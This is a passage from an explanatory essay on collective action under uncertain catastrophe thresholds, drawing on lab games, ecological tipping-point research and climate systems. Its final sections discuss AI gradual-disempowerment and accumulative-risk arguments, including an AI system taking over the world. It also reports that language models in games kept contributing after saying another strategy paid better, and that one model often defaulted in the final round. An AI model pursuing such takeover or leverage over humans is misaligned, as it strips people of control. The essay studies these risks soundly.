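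The effect of uncertainty was also modest. Groups with an unknown threshold gave a little over $90 on average, enough for about a three-in-four chance of keeping their money. This was far more than the $36 or so that selfish players would have given. It was also less than 20% below the average for a third set of groups, which knew the threshold and had a 50% chance of losing everything if they missed it. Yet no group with an unknown threshold gave enough to guarantee safety, so a success rate that counts only guaranteed safety can make a moderate fall in contributions look like a collapse.

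In half of the groups, three players started with $50 and three with $30. Unequal wealth did not reduce contributions under any of the three descriptions. With the fixed target and gradually falling risk, the unequal groups did better, but the experimenters suspected this was a fluke. An earlier experiment found that inequality made groups less likely to reach a known threshold, while two others found no significant effect. Inequality therefore doesn't always prevent cooperation, though nobody has shown that it is harmless.

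### Overestimating an uncertain pool

Older experiments found that uncertainty can also do harm in a different way. From around 1990, David Budescu, Amnon Rapoport, Ramzi Suleiman and others studied groups that shared a pool of uncertain size. Each player requested an amount, and if the requests added up to more than the pool, everyone got nothing. This setup is closer to the ten-party example because people decide how much to take rather than how much to give.

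When the possible sizes of the pool were more spread out, players tended to think it was larger. They asked for more and expected others to do the same. One explanation is that people wrongly associate a more variable quantity with a higher average. Other possible explanations are wishful thinking and a bias in the player's own favour.

The ten parties could make the same mistake. If they know that the threshold lies between 100 and 200 but feel it is probably near 180, they may go far beyond 100 even if each of them cares about all ten. Explaining the odds better would remedy this, but it would not help against free riding, which benefits a party even when everyone understands the odds perfectly.

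Barrett and Dannenberg tried to rule out such misunderstandings with the wheel, worked examples and questions that tested whether students understood the game, so free riding better explains their results. They also point out that the older experiments usually found that uncertainty harmed cooperation only when the range became far wider, and that players in those experiments could not communicate.

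Some experiments have found that uncertainty about the threshold can help cooperation. As Dannenberg and colleagues recount, Suleiman and colleagues found in 2001 that it increased cooperation when the average threshold was high and reduced it when the average was low. Koji Kotani and colleagues found that a moderate amount of uncertainty could be beneficial and a large amount harmful. McBride reported in 2010 that uncertainty hampered cooperation on a project of low value but could increase it when the value was high, which fits his model of neighbours writing to City Hall.

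### A different result in Vienna

The evidence from Magdeburg is less convincing because other laboratories have not found the same thing. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, used a very similar game with 580 students in Vienna, again in groups of ten with proposals and pledges. In the three versions that added up contributions as in Magdeburg, uncertainty did not significantly harm cooperation.

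| | Magdeburg | Vienna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average chance of avoiding catastrophe, threshold known | 80% | 60% |
| Same, threshold between 140 and 160 | 0% | 74% |
| Same, threshold between 100 and 200 | Under 1% | 50% |
| Cost of each chip after the first ten | €1 | €0.50 |
| Dividing line implied by the model | 15.8 | About 33 |
| Practice rounds | Five | None |

Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Vienna students kept their promises. Students in both cities pledged similar amounts. In Vienna, average contributions did not differ significantly from pledges, while in Magdeburg the groups with the widest range gave only about half of what they had pledged. The practice rounds may explain this, because the Magdeburg students had five chances to watch people break their word before playing for real money.

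But broken promises can't be the whole explanation. The Vienna students also played a round without proposals or pledges, and uncertainty did no harm there. Their average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 30% with a known threshold and 37% with the widest range.

The price of the expensive chips may matter more. At €0.50 a chip, the model's dividing line moves from 15.8 to about 33. The model then predicts success for a range of 140 to 160, which is what the Vienna groups achieved.

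Their result for the range of 100 to 200 does contradict the model, which predicts that nobody will contribute. Here too, Vienna was an easier test. A player there gained about €0.30 by holding back an expensive chip, compared with €0.80 in Magdeburg. Each expensive chip also returned a total of €0.50 to the group, the same as it cost, so a generous player could contribute one without making the group poorer. In Magdeburg, the group lost €0.50 on every expensive chip that failed to prevent the catastrophe.

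Both experiments were also small, with ten groups in each of these versions. Carlsson and colleagues calculated that seven groups would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Magdeburg. So their results are good evidence that uncertainty doesn't always destroy cooperation, but they can't rule out a moderate effect.

Uncertainty greatly reduced the chance of success in another part of the Vienna experiment, where the group was safe only if every member reached the threshold individually. Controlling a contagious disease can work like this, because one careless country can undo the work of the rest. When the threshold was known to be 15 chips each, nine of ten groups succeeded. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, the average chance of success fell to 15%, although the average contribution hardly changed. A few players gave little or nothing, and the others could not make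 up for them. Most diffuse harms add up across contributors, so the versions of the experiment that pooled contributions are usually a better guide to them.

In a 2025 summary of the experimental literature, Hurlstone and colleagues wrote that coordination collapses when the threshold is uncertain and that catastrophe is then "all but guaranteed". The Vienna results show that this is too strong.

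### Language models as players

Companies increasingly use language models to act for people, including in decisions about shared resources, so researchers have begun testing the models in the same games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games of Milinski's design with five commercial models. The target was known, and the chance of losing everything after missing it ranged from zero to 100%.

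Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could not help anyone. When asked which strategy paid better, three mostly answered correctly but kept contributing about the same amount. Milinski's human groups, however, gave up when the risk was low.

If a model's choices don't depend on the odds, they might not depend on uncertainty about a threshold either. An experiment that found no effect of uncertainty on such models would therefore be weak evidence about people, but it would still be useful to anyone planning to let the models negotiate.

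The games also showed that one unreliable member can make a group fail when it aims exactly at a known threshold. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time. When Qwen3-235B, which often stopped paying in the last round, replaced one of the six players, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of models that routinely paid too much could still reach the target with Qwen3-235B as a member. The two Magdeburg groups that failed with a known threshold did so for a similar reason, as one player in each fell far short. Groups therefore have reason to leave a margin for unreliable members even when they know the threshold.

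*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a fixed threshold, a minimum number of contributors. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a game with a hidden threshold, but crossing it brings a reward rather than harm. The agents know only that a shared project will produce returns once their combined contributions are large enough. Agents who keep contributing will eventually find the threshold and can then stop, whereas people who search for a catastrophic threshold find it only by crossing it.

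### What would settle the question

The Magdeburg and Vienna experiments differed in both price and practice, so a new experiment should vary the two separately. A threshold between 138 and 162 would be a good test because, for a range 24 chips wide, the model predicts that cooperation will fail when expensive chips cost €1 but can succeed when they cost €0.50. Running both prices with and without practice rounds would show whether the lower price or inexperience explains the Vienna result.

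The new experiment would also need more than ten groups in each version. If each group's result is recorded only as success or failure, it would take nearly 400 groups per version, or almost 4,000 people in groups of ten, to reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50%. Researchers can realistically find out whether the effect is large, but not whether it is exactly zero.

More experiments with students won't answer every objection. Barrett and Dannenberg list twelve earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds, and all but one used students. Their own players risked €15 and received €20 in advance so that nobody would lose their own money. A government deciding whether to close coal mines faces much larger costs and has to answer to voters. Angioloni (2024) moved closer to real decisions in *Farmers cooperation to improve water quality under scientific uncertainty*, recruiting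 140 livestock farmers in Northern Ireland for an experiment with four degrees of uncertainty. Farmers know the costs of controlling pollution, but in the experiment they still weren't making decisions about their own land.

Longer games would help too, because Diekert's model suggests that patient parties who meet repeatedly can keep to a limit that would fail if they chose only once. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* draws on two Spanish experiments in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. The threshold was known and applied to each day separately. Researchers could make the same format closer to a cumulative harm by using an unknown threshold that applies to the running total.

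Fisheries could provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Regional organisations regularly negotiate catch limits, and scientists know the dangerous level much more precisely for some stocks than for others. If Barrett is right, fleets should keep to the limits more often where that level is well known. A simple comparison could mislead, because well-studied stocks may also be more valuable and better policed. A better test would be a stock for which a new survey method narrowed the estimated range of the dangerous level while the stock's value, fleets and policing stayed the same. If overfishing then fell, that would support Barrett's claim much more strongly than laboratory games do.

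## Whether there is a threshold, and whether it can be seen in time

Experimenters tell the players in a laboratory game that a threshold exists, but governments setting a real limit may not know even whether there is one. If there is, signs that it is near might reveal where it lies, and on Barrett's account that knowledge would also make a shared limit easier to maintain.

### Thousands of measurements, few thresholds

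In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues searched for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of many earlier ones. The meta-analyses covered about 4,600 measurements of how ecosystems had responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. The researchers found little statistical evidence of thresholds, according to *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022), which Hillebrand co-wrote.

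Stronger pressure changed the response in 23 of the 36 data sets, but that would happen with or without a threshold. If some ecosystems had tipped and others had not, the responses should also have become much more varied above some level of pressure. Only three data sets fitted that pattern, those on mammals under changing land use, corals in warming water and the respiration of soil microbes after fertilising. Tipped and untipped ecosystems should also form two separate clusters, but no data set contained them.

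Weak pressures sometimes had large effects, changing some ecosystem properties more than fivefold. Hillebrand therefore objects to waiting for a clear tipping point before acting. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), he warns that small changes can add up unnoticed while people's idea of a healthy ecosystem shifts with them.

Without a threshold, each unit adds to the damage, but no particular total causes a sudden jump. Suppose the ten parties still gain 1 per unit, but a total of S does damage of S²/200. The best total is 100, where they gain 100 and suffer damage of 50. At 90 or 110 the net gain is 49.5 instead of 50, so missing the best total by a tenth reduces the net gain by only 1%. They could still agree on a ceiling of 100 as a convenient stopping point, but the units it allowed would still do half as much damage as good.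 A charge on each unit might work equally well. The parties would also be in a prisoners' dilemma, with no fear of a threshold to keep them within the ceiling.

### The charge that a threshold licenses harm

Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) argued in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* that believing in a threshold is itself harmful. The belief encourages harm below the limit, and people may take the lack of visible collapse as permission to keep depleting nature. Managers may also stop trusting scientists who announce a catastrophe that nobody can see.

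In one of their examples, advisers recommended planting hardy tree species and thinning woods to encourage growth, so as to keep European timber production away from a supposed tipping point. Those measures endanger old forests, veteran trees and the many species that depend on them. This is good evidence that protecting one quantity can damage another, but weaker evidence against thresholds, because a limit that protected only timber would have done the same harm even if it had been chosen for some other reason.

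Their case against a global threshold for extinctions is stronger. After Polynesians settled Hawaii about 1,500 years ago, so many island species died out that the extinction rate for the whole world would have been exceptional, even averaged over a decade. The losses mattered locally, but they had no obvious way to tip ecosystems on the continents. A worldwide average extinction rate gives little information about which species have gone or what depended on them.

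Proponents of the planetary boundaries framework replied to critics that a boundary does not presuppose a threshold. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm answered in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that they struggled to distinguish the framework's boundaries, tipping points and safe operating spaces. They would rather have managers measure how far ecosystems change under pressure, how much they fluctuate, how quickly they recover and how long they last. Scientists also measure recovery and fluctuation to look for an approaching threshold, so this advice is useful whichever side is right.

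### Shifts in single ecosystems

Researchers who study one ecosystem at a time report thresholds much more often. Norberg and colleagues list apparent shifts between clear and murky lakes, between coral and algae on reefs, and between moist and dry regional climates. A journal special feature on long-term ecological records describes sediment evidence that ecosystems reorganised repeatedly, including some changes that short studies would miss.

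Evidence from forests is more mixed. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* compared plots that had lost different shares of their living trees. The number of species of fungi, lichens and ground plants changed abruptly at certain levels of loss, but soil respiration was the only measure of how the forest functioned that did. This may explain part of the disagreement, since Hillebrand and colleagues measured functions such as plant growth, not which species were present.

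In *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* (2020), Newbold, Tittensor and colleagues simulated whole food webs in Uganda, France, the Gobi Desert and the Libyan Desert while removing an extra 1% of plant growth each year. The level of removal at which near-total collapse began ranged from below 50% to above 90%, depending on the place. When they raised removal to 95% and then slowly reduced it to zero, the ecosystems in France and the two deserts did not return to their original state. The simulated food webs could not be resupplied with animals from undisturbed land, which makes recovery harder than it would be in some real places.

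If thresholds differ this much from place to place, pooling the data can hide them. If 100 lakes each flip abruptly from clear to murky, the first at 101 units of pollution, the next at 102 and so on up to 200, their average damage rises in a straight line. With perfect measurements, the clear and murky lakes would still form two clusters, but random variation soon blurs them. Hillebrand and colleagues found this in simulated data, where modest noise made real thresholds undetectable.

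They concluded that thresholds nobody can detect are a poor basis for policy. Researchers in Stockholm and Utrecht replied that managers still have reason for caution if they know a threshold might exist, and that ignoring partial evidence could lead to irreversible damage. Norberg and colleagues help reconcile the two sides by separating two kinds of research. Case studies can establish that some ecosystems have thresholds, but not how common they are, because journals prefer clear examples. Pooled studies address that question but can miss many thresholds.

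In the example of the 100 lakes, a manager responsible for one lake with a threshold at 150 has good reason to keep its pollution below 150. A government that sets the same limit of 130 for every lake lets 30 of them cross their thresholds, and each unit by which it tightens the limit protects one more. No level between 100 and 200 therefore stands out as the right national limit, even though every lake has a threshold. Separate limits for each lake would work better, provided somebody can locate the thresholds. Newbold and colleagues likewise argue that any planetary boundary for biodiversity may have to differ by region.

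A government that wrongly assumes it can undo any damage may leave later generations with a lake or forest that will not recover. Wrongly assuming that a threshold is close can also do harm because, as Norberg and colleagues point out, it can make people think collapse is inevitable and give up.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Most early-warning signals rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears its threshold. A storm or a hot month may push a lake's algae above their usual level. In a healthy lake, plants and grazing animals soon bring them back down. Those restoring forces weaken as the lake approaches its threshold and vanish when the lake reaches it.

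A simple model shows how this appears in measurements:

next month's deviation = *a* × this month's deviation + new disturbance

Here *a* is the share of a deviation that remains after a month. The table shows the effect of a single disturbance of 8 units, then two statistics for a lake that receives a random disturbance every month. Autocorrelation measures how closely each month resembles the one before, and variance measures how widely the values fluctuate. The random disturbances have a variance of 1.

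| Share left after a month | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | Autocorrelation | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 |

Autocorrelation equals *a*, and variance is 1 ÷ (1 − *a*²). Both rise as recovery slows, because the effects of each disturbance last longer and combine with those of later ones. An observer can therefore look for these increases in ordinary monitoring data without knowing where the threshold is.

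In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to a Michigan lake dominated by small fish, and monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone. The bass reorganised the food web, and warning signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before the change was complete.

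In *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), Michael Pace, Carpenter and others later tried acting on a warning. They fertilised a lake to cause an algal bloom and stopped once the warning signals passed a level they had chosen in advance. The algae soon fell back to about the level of an unfertilised lake, while a lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. Together these experiments are good evidence that warnings can work when scientists measure a small lake intensively and control the pressure on it. Few managers can do either, and the scientists also knew which change to look for.

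### False alarms and silent shifts

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) are more cautious about ordinary monitoring in their review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. Scientists usually calculate the signals over a moving window, such as the latest 40 measurements, and check whether the signals are rising. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 measurements per window and, as a starting point, a window half as long as the whole record. The record would then need 60 to 100 measurements, which would take 60 to 100 years to collect if a lake's managers sampled it annually.

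Short records make real signals hard to distinguish from chance. With 30 measurements from each of two periods, random error in the difference between their autocorrelations is typically about 0.2, which is as large as a real rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

A signal can also appear when nothing is wrong. In the table, variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3 as the share of a disturbance left after a month goes from 50% to 90%. It would rise just as much if the lake stayed healthy but more erratic weather made the disturbances twice as large. Autocorrelation would then stay at 0.5, so checking both measures helps, although a change of instruments can distort both. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend estimating the speed of recovery directly where possible, for example by slightly disturbing the system on purpose.

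False alarms can outnumber correct ones when few systems are in danger. Suppose 5 of 100 lakes are approaching a threshold, and a test detects 4 of them but also gives a false alarm for a tenth of the other 95. It would flag 13 or 14 lakes, only 4 of them in danger. That might justify monitoring all the flagged lakes more often, but probably not closing every farm in their catchments. Even a correct signal doesn't establish that a catastrophe is coming, because recovery can also slow before a gradual, easily reversed change.

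Some shifts give no warning of this kind:

- A random fluctuation can push a system into a different state while its threshold is still some way off.
- A single large shock can do the same, as when one marine heatwave kills a coral reef.
- Pressure can rise too fast for a system to adjust, even though the system would have coped with the same total if it had risen slowly.

The last of these matters especially for cumulative limits, since a ceiling on the total would not prevent it without a limit on the speed of increase as well.

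In some models, variance and autocorrelation fall rather than rise as a system nears a threshold, because the system recovers faster within a narrowing range of conditions from which it can recover at all. An observer who looks only for rising values would mistake growing danger for improving health. The absence of a warning is therefore not a good reason to raise a limit.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

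Predicting when a collapse will happen is harder still. The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Continuous measurements across the ocean began only in 2004, so in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used northern Atlantic sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, and by extending the trend they estimated a collapse in about 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

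In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the temperature records and the way they calculated the substitute, and the same method gave tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. This is a strong reason to distrust any particular date, but it is not evidence that the circulation is safe.

In 2024, René van Westen and colleagues reported that slowly adding fresh water to a detailed climate model made the circulation collapse. They proposed a warning sign based on how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which has a clearer physical meaning than variance. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues examined 34 models under extreme warming or meltwater. The circulation weakened but never stopped entirely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing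 deep water to the surface.

Also in 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that the deep overturning in the northern Atlantic eventually shut down in all nine high-emission simulations that ran beyond 2100. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a collapse, since a weak circulation driven by southern winds can survive after the northern part has failed. The northern part matters more for Europe's climate. A limit meant to protect the circulation has to specify whether it is supposed to prevent the failure of the northern part or of the whole circulation.

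### Time to stop, and time to turn back

A warning's usefulness depends on how quickly people can respond. Suppose that in the ten-party example a reliable signal always appeared 10 units before the threshold. The parties could raise their total one unit at a time and stop when they saw it. They would reach 140 on average without crossing the threshold, compared with 100 if they stopped at the cautious end of the range. They would also know exactly where the threshold was, so nobody could gain by breaking the limit. But if existing projects added another 20 units after the decision to stop, the signal would come too late to keep them from crossing.

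However, a slow system may recover from a short overshoot, a period spent above the threshold, if the pressure falls again before the shift has gone too far. Paul Ritchie and colleagues (2021) set out the conditions in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*. Just past a threshold, the forces driving the change are still weak, so the system moves slowly. For a common type of threshold, the safe duration is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the overshoot's height.

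If an ice sheet could survive 100 years with warming that peaked 0.2°C above its threshold, it could survive only about 50 years if the peak were 0.8°C above. Ritchie and colleagues expect ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation to tolerate longer overshoots than systems that respond quickly, such as monsoons and the Amazon forest. A limit for a slow system can therefore include a deadline for returning below it, but a fast system may allow no overshoot.

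Even a survivable overshoot can do harm. In *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades in a network model*, Nico Wunderling and colleagues (2023) modelled four linked parts of the climate and found that overshoots raised the risk of tipping by up to 72%, even if temperatures later settled within the range set by the Paris Agreement. Planning to overshoot also depends on people being able to reduce the pressure in time. For carbon dioxide, that may mean removing large amounts from the air, which costs much more than avoiding many of the emissions would have.

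Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that critical slowing down appears only if the pressure on a system changes slowly compared with the system itself. Humans are warming the planet much faster than an ice sheet can adjust. Slow systems, which allow the longest overshoots, may therefore give the least useful statistical warning.

### What people do with a warning

Even if a clear signal arrives in time, people still have to act on it together. Hurlstone and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 staff and students at the University of Western Australia. They used the version of Milinski's game in which players lose 90% of their remaining money if their group misses the threshold. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise announcement that, in effect, scientists had narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. Each version of the experiment had ten groups.

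| Threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The first warning removed 70% of the uncertainty and had no reliable effect. The second removed 90%, and groups that received it then contributed clearly more than groups that received no warning. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 42% to 61%. That rise was not statistically significant, but with ten groups per version the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

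Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left them with a 50% chance of disaster that another $2 from each player would have removed. This is a problem for the view that a limit should be set at the cautious end of the uncertain range, because the players knew exactly where that end was and most stopped short of it.

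A warning may also show that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in 2026 in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people online and divided them into 150 groups of five, with 25 groups playing each of six versions of the game. Each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 each, and the rules were otherwise much the same. In this game, a closer threshold means the group must contribute more.

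| Threshold in tokens | Groups that gave at least 100 | Groups that gave at least 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 throughout | 100% | Not needed |
| 50–150 throughout | 80% | Not compared |
| 150 throughout | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 throughout | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

Both warnings sharply raised contributions in the second half of the game. But groups that received a warning were not significantly more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start. If the old threshold stands for 2°C of warming and the new one for 1.5°C, as Hurlstone and colleagues tentatively suggest, a warning might help the world stay below 2°C but not below 1.5°C.

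The timing of the warning explains part of this result. By halfway, the warned groups had contributed about 60 tokens, roughly what would have been best for them under the original range. Five players giving the maximum of 4 tokens in each of the five remaining rounds could add only 100, so reaching 150 required nine-tenths of what they could still give. With a range of 135 to 165, a group starting from 60 would have needed 105 more tokens to be certain of safety, which was impossible. The experiment is therefore better evidence about late warnings than about warnings in general. The lateness of a warning could matter just as much in a race between AI developers.

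Even when everyone knew the higher threshold of 150 from the start, over a third of groups missed it. A player who gave a fair share of 30 tokens kept 10 if the group succeeded, while one who gave nothing kept 4 if it failed. With a threshold of 100, these amounts were 20 and 4. Removing uncertainty is therefore not enough when success leaves people with little more than failure does.

Groups facing a threshold range of 50 to 150 gave about as much as groups with a known threshold of 100, which is in one respect more encouraging than the Magdeburg results. Hurlstone and colleagues attribute this to the range being narrower than in earlier repeated games. The range had little effect on the contribution that was best for the group as a whole, and groups stayed close to that amount.

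They also found that pledges made in the second half of the game predicted total contributions well, while pledges made at the start did not. They recommend that governments submit new climate pledges after any precise warning. Governments would also need plans for what to do next. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* reports that detection of climate tipping points is improving, but that institutions lack agreed triggers for action and the authority to respond.

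### Paying to learn where the threshold is

Warnings in these experiments were free, but learning about real thresholds takes satellites, ocean moorings and decades of fieldwork. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, October 2026) models parties who can buy that knowledge. Each member of a group of eight contributes either a tenth of its wealth or nothing towards avoiding a disaster. The threshold is the number of contributors the group needs, and if there are too few, everyone may lose everything. Members can pay a fee to learn the threshold before deciding. Over time, they tend to copy whoever is doing better.

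Information is valuable to a member only if it could change that member's decision. Suppose each member has wealth of 1, contributing costs 0.10, and three of the other seven members are contributing. The threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and a group that falls short has an 80% chance of losing everything. Another contribution helps only if the threshold is 4. Without information, contributing reduces the expected loss by 0.8 ÷ 9, or about 0.09, which is less than it costs, so the member does not contribute. An informed member contributes only when the threshold is 4, and then gains 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The threshold is 4 one time in nine, so the information is worth 0.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.08.

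In this model, information is never worth more to a member than the cost of contributing. Making it available at a tenth of that cost made groups more successful at almost every level of risk. But when it cost as much as a contribution, few members bought it, and groups did worse than when it was unavailable.

The favourable case may not apply to a problem like climate change, even though research costs far less than cutting emissions. Paying the fee in the model reveals the exact threshold, whereas research usually only narrows the range somewhat. Hurlstone and colleagues' experiments suggest that a somewhat narrower range may change very little.

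Fernández Domingos and colleagues also let buyers share what they had learned. One informed member could then coordinate a whole group, and groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk. But sharing also allowed a new kind of free riding, in which members relied on others to pay for the research. When risk was low, buyers did worse than those who used their information for free. When risk was high enough for cooperation to become established, buyers did better, because free riders were left uninformed whenever nobody in their group had paid. These results are a reason to fund threshold research jointly rather than wait for volunteers.

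They then placed the parties in a network where information passed from neighbour to neighbour. Random errors did little harm. Deliberate falsehoods, from a source that always claimed no contributions were necessary, reduced success and did up to three times as much damage when the source was a well-connected member. The falsehoods misled only free riders, who acted on whatever message reached them first, because buyers had checked the threshold themselves. Falsehoods spread less far when there were more buyers, and groups recovered once the source was gone.

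## Which diffuse harms from AI might have a threshold

Two papers claim that harms from AI can add up to an irreversible change, as phosphorus can in a lake. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes many separate harms weakening society until a shock brings it down. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect people to lose influence as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on them. Lake managers can measure phosphorus and may eventually learn how much is too much, but neither paper estimates where the threshold for AI harms lies.

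### Many small harms and one shock

Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if a single event, such as a very powerful AI system taking over the world, would cause the catastrophe. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms build up first. Grey and Segerie (2025) use the same division in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and count mass unemployment and overdependence on AI as accumulative risks.

Her main example is set in 2040. Fakes have ruined public debate, criminals steal people's identities by hacking their smart appliances, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives all this until a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

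In this account, the dangerous total depends on the size of the next shock. Suppose that when the ten parties' total is S, their society can survive any shock smaller than 200 − S. One shock arrives each year and is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100. A total of 100 is still safe, but at 120 there is a 20% chance of collapse each year, or 89% over ten years. In the original example, reaching 120 without crossing the threshold proved that 120 was safe, whereas here a year at 120 without collapse shows only that the year's shock was below 80.

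The 2040 story is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely one is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that such disruption would be permanent, because the world recovered.

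A larger problem is that the harms have no common unit. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gases, but scientists can express methane as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and no such conversion exists between deepfakes and lost jobs. She suggests using expert judgement, past trends and regular monitoring to set a critical threshold, but treats its value as outside the scope of her paper.

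### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues note that people have some influence even where they have no vote, because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. States funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and AI could put every state in a similar position by doing most of the work and generating most of the revenue.

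The tipping point would come from these losses reinforcing one another. Voters might respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. They would then rely on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. Meanwhile, the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. At some point people would have too little influence left to regain any of what they had lost, and Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence with no realistic means of restoring it, but does not specify how to measure either condition.

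*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes the idea. Institutions can keep humans at least as well off as they were before AI only while the AI's dependence on humans, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that humans need. As an invented example, suppose humans need a share of 20 and the AI would lose 8 in a conflict. Institutions can then protect humans only while the AI's dependence on them exceeds 12. A fall in dependence from 40 to 13 leaves that protection possible, but a further fall to 11 removes it.

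This condition at least identifies a control variable, the AI's dependence on humans, although nobody yet knows how to measure it. The result also holds only if the AI wants what humans have. Laws that still bound the AI after humans lost their leverage would protect humans on either side of the threshold.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more practical measurements, including labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Some obvious indicators, such as wages, could mislead. In a simplified model they present, wages grow as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. Anyone monitoring wages would see them rise until shortly before the collapse, much as the managers of northern cod saw steady catches per hour while the stock shrank.

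The link between these measurements and the harm is also disputed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. If that is possible, AI systems could make most corporate decisions without any loss to people. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the key thresholds as an open research question. A year and a half later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

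### Resistance, ownership and time to respond

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both works include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice harm and organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which would make a single global threshold less likely.

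The criticism is fair, since neither work shows that the harmful feedback would be stronger than the resistance. But resistance doesn't rule out a threshold. The plants in a clear lake also resist the effects of phosphorus, and the threshold is the point at which they no longer can. The Luddites are an awkward example, because Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička's alternative scenario is a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. A limit on accumulated harm might not prevent such an upheaval, which could happen before much harm had accumulated.

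*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, raises a different objection. Even if nobody earns wages, the income will still go to the people who own the companies and the computers, so a few people will likely become very powerful rather than everyone losing power. The notes estimate that everyone losing power while AI systems do what their makers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

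This is a good argument against the claim that all humans would lose influence. It matters less to whether a threshold exists, because the majority could reach a point where they can't regain their influence, whether they lost it to machines or to a few owners.

Another argument in the notes is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help, once people understand it better. This is true if the harm becomes visible while people can still reverse it. Lake Veluwe visibly deteriorated for many years, but the authorities reduced its phosphorus only after the plants had gone. Disempowerment would also reduce people's ability to respond to it.

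Narrower harms are easier to test, because somebody can measure them.

### The curl bug reports

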